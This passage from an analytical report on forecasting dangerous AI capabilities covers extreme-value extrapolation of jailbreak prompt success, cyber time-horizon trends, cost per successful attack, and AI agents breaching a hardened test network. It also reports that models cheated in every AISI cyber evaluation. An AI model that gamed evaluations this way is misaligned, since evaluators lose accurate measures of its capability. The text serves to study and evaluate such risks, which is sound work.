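4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one prompt in 100,000.

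Suppose the top 1% of prompts each work with probability p of at least 0.03%, and the top 0.1% with at least 1.8%. Between these cutoffs, −ln p falls from about 8 to about 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 should work about 14% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 37%. A developer who had tried only 1,000 prompts would then have reason to expect a serious failure, even though the cutoff for the top 0.1% was below 2%.

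Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and low forecasts give false reassurance.

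They also used the forecasts to plan a search. A tester with a fixed budget could write many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and had to predict which would find the prompt with the higher elicitation probability. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time.

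*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* never extrapolates by more than a factor of 1,000. Because the line depends on only ten values, an unusual set of test prompts can tilt it badly, and a small set may contain nothing from the part of the distribution that matters. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. That assumption fails when people study a model's refusals and adapt, or when they start using the model for something new. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory and estimates each prompt's risk more efficiently, but its forecast makes the same assumption about new prompts.

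For long searches, the main obstacle is measuring the probability of success. A computer can calculate the probability of a harmful sentence in one pass, but a 15-hour break-in has countless possible routes, so evaluators would have to run the agent repeatedly. If a task has no successes in 100 runs, they have no value to extrapolate from. The method would work better on groups of related tasks where the agent already succeeds occasionally on some. It also predicts only what one model will do at a larger scale, not what a better model will do.

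### Time horizons

Time horizons are based on easier tasks, so they don't require a success on the dangerous task itself. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs the AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

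A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the last group, so a time horizon can't be converted directly into a cost per success.

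If a horizon of H doubles every d months, it reaches a target length L after d × log2(L/H) months. Estimates of d can change quickly. For cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months since late 2024. For a model with a two-hour horizon, this revision shortens the forecast time to reach a 40-hour horizon from 35 months to 20. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI published these results in May 2026 and said it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

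Two other estimates from the first half of 2026 are similar:

| Tasks | Reliability | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, AISI, before Mythos Preview | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| Software, AISI's calculation from METR's data, before Mythos Preview | 80% | 4.2 months |

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the Lyptus figure, along with a longer doubling time of 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. The studies' agreement is some evidence that the recent pace is real, although they use similar methods and overlapping sets of models. When AISI left out any one model, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

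All of these figures depend on the token limit. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, it measured a sevenfold gain in horizon, which equals 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. A forecaster who ignores the limit could therefore expect a capability a year later than it arrives for an actor who is willing to pay for 20 times as many tokens.

AISI kept the low limit partly because the models succeeded so often without it that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit. METR's tasks have also become too easy, and it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

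METR also deliberately excludes looking for needles in a ten-million-word haystack from its long tasks, because many people or AI agents could divide the work. This definition makes sense for measuring how well an agent sustains a complicated project. But some searches for software flaws can be divided in the same way, so a developer with thousands of agents could do much of that work even if each agent had a short time horizon.

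### Mythos Preview against the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached a level on this index that a forecaster extending the trend since early 2025 would have expected around November, about seven months later (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

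An error of seven months is large for a defender who needs time to prepare, but it corresponds to a fairly small error in cost. If the cost per success falls tenfold a year, seven months is equivalent to a factor of 3.8, and 13 months to a factor of 12. A forecaster who had allowed for a tenfold error in today's cost would have covered the central estimate of seven months.

The evidence about finding new flaws is much harder to use. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in credits, to secure their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model rather than higher spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Without a record of what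 each organisation spent, nobody can calculate the cost per success before and after the release.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the curl code library, along with four false alarms. This is weak evidence about the model's ability, because curl is one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, and earlier scans with other AI tools had already removed the flaws that were easiest to find. The cost per success on a well-searched program can rise even while models improve.

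### Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy network was harder to forecast because the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with the two Astra models. AISI spent five months building it and, according to its chief executive, expected it to hold for much longer. Constantin reports that all 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, as did all 11 completed runs with GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be luck.

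None of the methods based on success could have predicted when this would happen. Before GPT-6 Astra there was no cost per success to measure, and Sol's failures put an upper bound only on Sol's own success rate. The horizon trends showed that cybersecurity ability was growing fast, but the tasks in AISI's set were already too short to measure the best models.

Several test conditions favoured the models, besides the disabled safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's other caveats:

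- An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as AISI had intended.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- One set of built-in Windows protections was off, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
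- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, and the goal was narrow.

However, AISI noted that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could each improve the results. The setup error is the most serious problem for a forecaster, because it removed a stage of the task and nobody knows what that stage would have cost. The result is still strong evidence that the models could do the remaining work, without a planted route, for a median of $168 and 73 million tokens. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

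The $168 median is not quite a cost per success, which needs the average over all runs, including GPT-6 Astra's unfinished ones. The difference hardly matters here, because $168 is far below the $10,000 budget in the earlier example. If an active defence and the missing stage together made a success 1,000 times as expensive, it would cost $168,000. That factor is invented and very large. Even so, $10,000 would be enough after 2.6 years if costs fell threefold a year, or after 1.2 years if they fell tenfold a year.

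Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Yet in AISI's tests, the model broke into Zero Energy, which is also a hardened network, every time. The two organisations used different targets, and AISI's setup error may explain part of the difference in results. "Hardened" is evidently too vague a description of difficulty to support a forecast.

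### Checking, defenders, cheating and clean tasks

Cheaper models don't lower the cost of human checking or laboratory work. If these cost $20,000 per success, an actor with $10,000 never reaches the threshold through cheaper models alone.

False alarms make checking more expensive. If one report in five is genuine and a specialist charges $500 to check each report, checking costs $2,500 per genuine flaw. Better models can reduce this cost too. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. If a model can also build a working demonstration of a flaw, the demonstration verifies the report.

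Many dangerous goals have no quick way to check success, and measured success rates probably overstate how well models can achieve them. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

Active defenders can limit how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting a defender who shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's total chance of success is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. Without a defender, at least one of 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Defenders provide much less protection when the attacker searches where they can't see it. An attacker who looks for flaws in a private copy of a program can fail thousands of times without alerting anyone.

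Cheating can make the measured cost too low. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, and rescores them. If half of the recorded successes were cheating, the true cost per success is double the measured one, and if that cost falls tenfold a year, the crossing comes 3.6 months later. That error is tolerable in a long forecast, but if all the successes are suspect, there may be no real capability to forecast. Some cheating takes skill, so evaluators should read what the model did before they discard a run.

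Test tasks also tend to be cleaner than real ones. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable kinds of work. Like any efficiency figure, a cost or a horizon applies to the problems in the test. For forecasting attacks, the most useful addition would be a small, secret set of realistic networks with working defences, on which evaluators test every new model. AISI says it is adding active defences to its simulations.

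### What a usable measure has to do

A measure can support a forecast of dangerous search only if it reflects how much the searcher has to spend. According to a note on metrics from METR (2026), a raw score is good enough when extra spending barely changes it, but not when the returns to spending are high. Those returns are high in cybersecurity, at least for recent models.

The measure should also give the same answer whatever baseline or space of possibilities the forecaster chooses. It should be informative both before a model's first success and after the model succeeds every time. Forecasters also need a record of past values to extrapolate from and a way to compare the result with an actor's budget.

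| Requirement | Bits per query | Bits beyond blind search | Cost per success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all the costs | No, only queries | No, only queries | Yes, if it includes failures and checking | No, the token limit has to be stated separately |
| Doesn't depend on an arbitrary baseline | No | No | Yes | Mostly, but it depends on which humans set the times |
| Informative before the first success | Only if the verifier gives partial scores | Only if the verifier gives partial scores | Gives only a lower limit | Yes, from easier tasks |
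| Informative when every run succeeds | Until one query is enough | Until one query is enough | Yes, because the cost can keep falling | No, it needs longer tasks |
| Has a record to extrapolate | No | Very little | A few comparisons | Yes, since 2019, from few models |
| Comparable with an actor's budget | No | No | Yes | Only indirectly |

Bits per query does worst. It favours short searches, so it is unsuitable even for comparing systems with different budgets. Bits beyond blind search is better suited to research on search methods, where researchers can agree on one baseline and one verifier.

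Before any model has done the dangerous task, the time horizon on easier tasks is the only one of the four measures with a past trend to extrapolate. After the first success, cost per success is more informative because it shows who can afford to repeat the task. Cost per success has a short record, but evaluators could build a longer one by keeping a few fixed tasks, running each new model on them at several token limits, and publishing the cost of every attempt, including failures.
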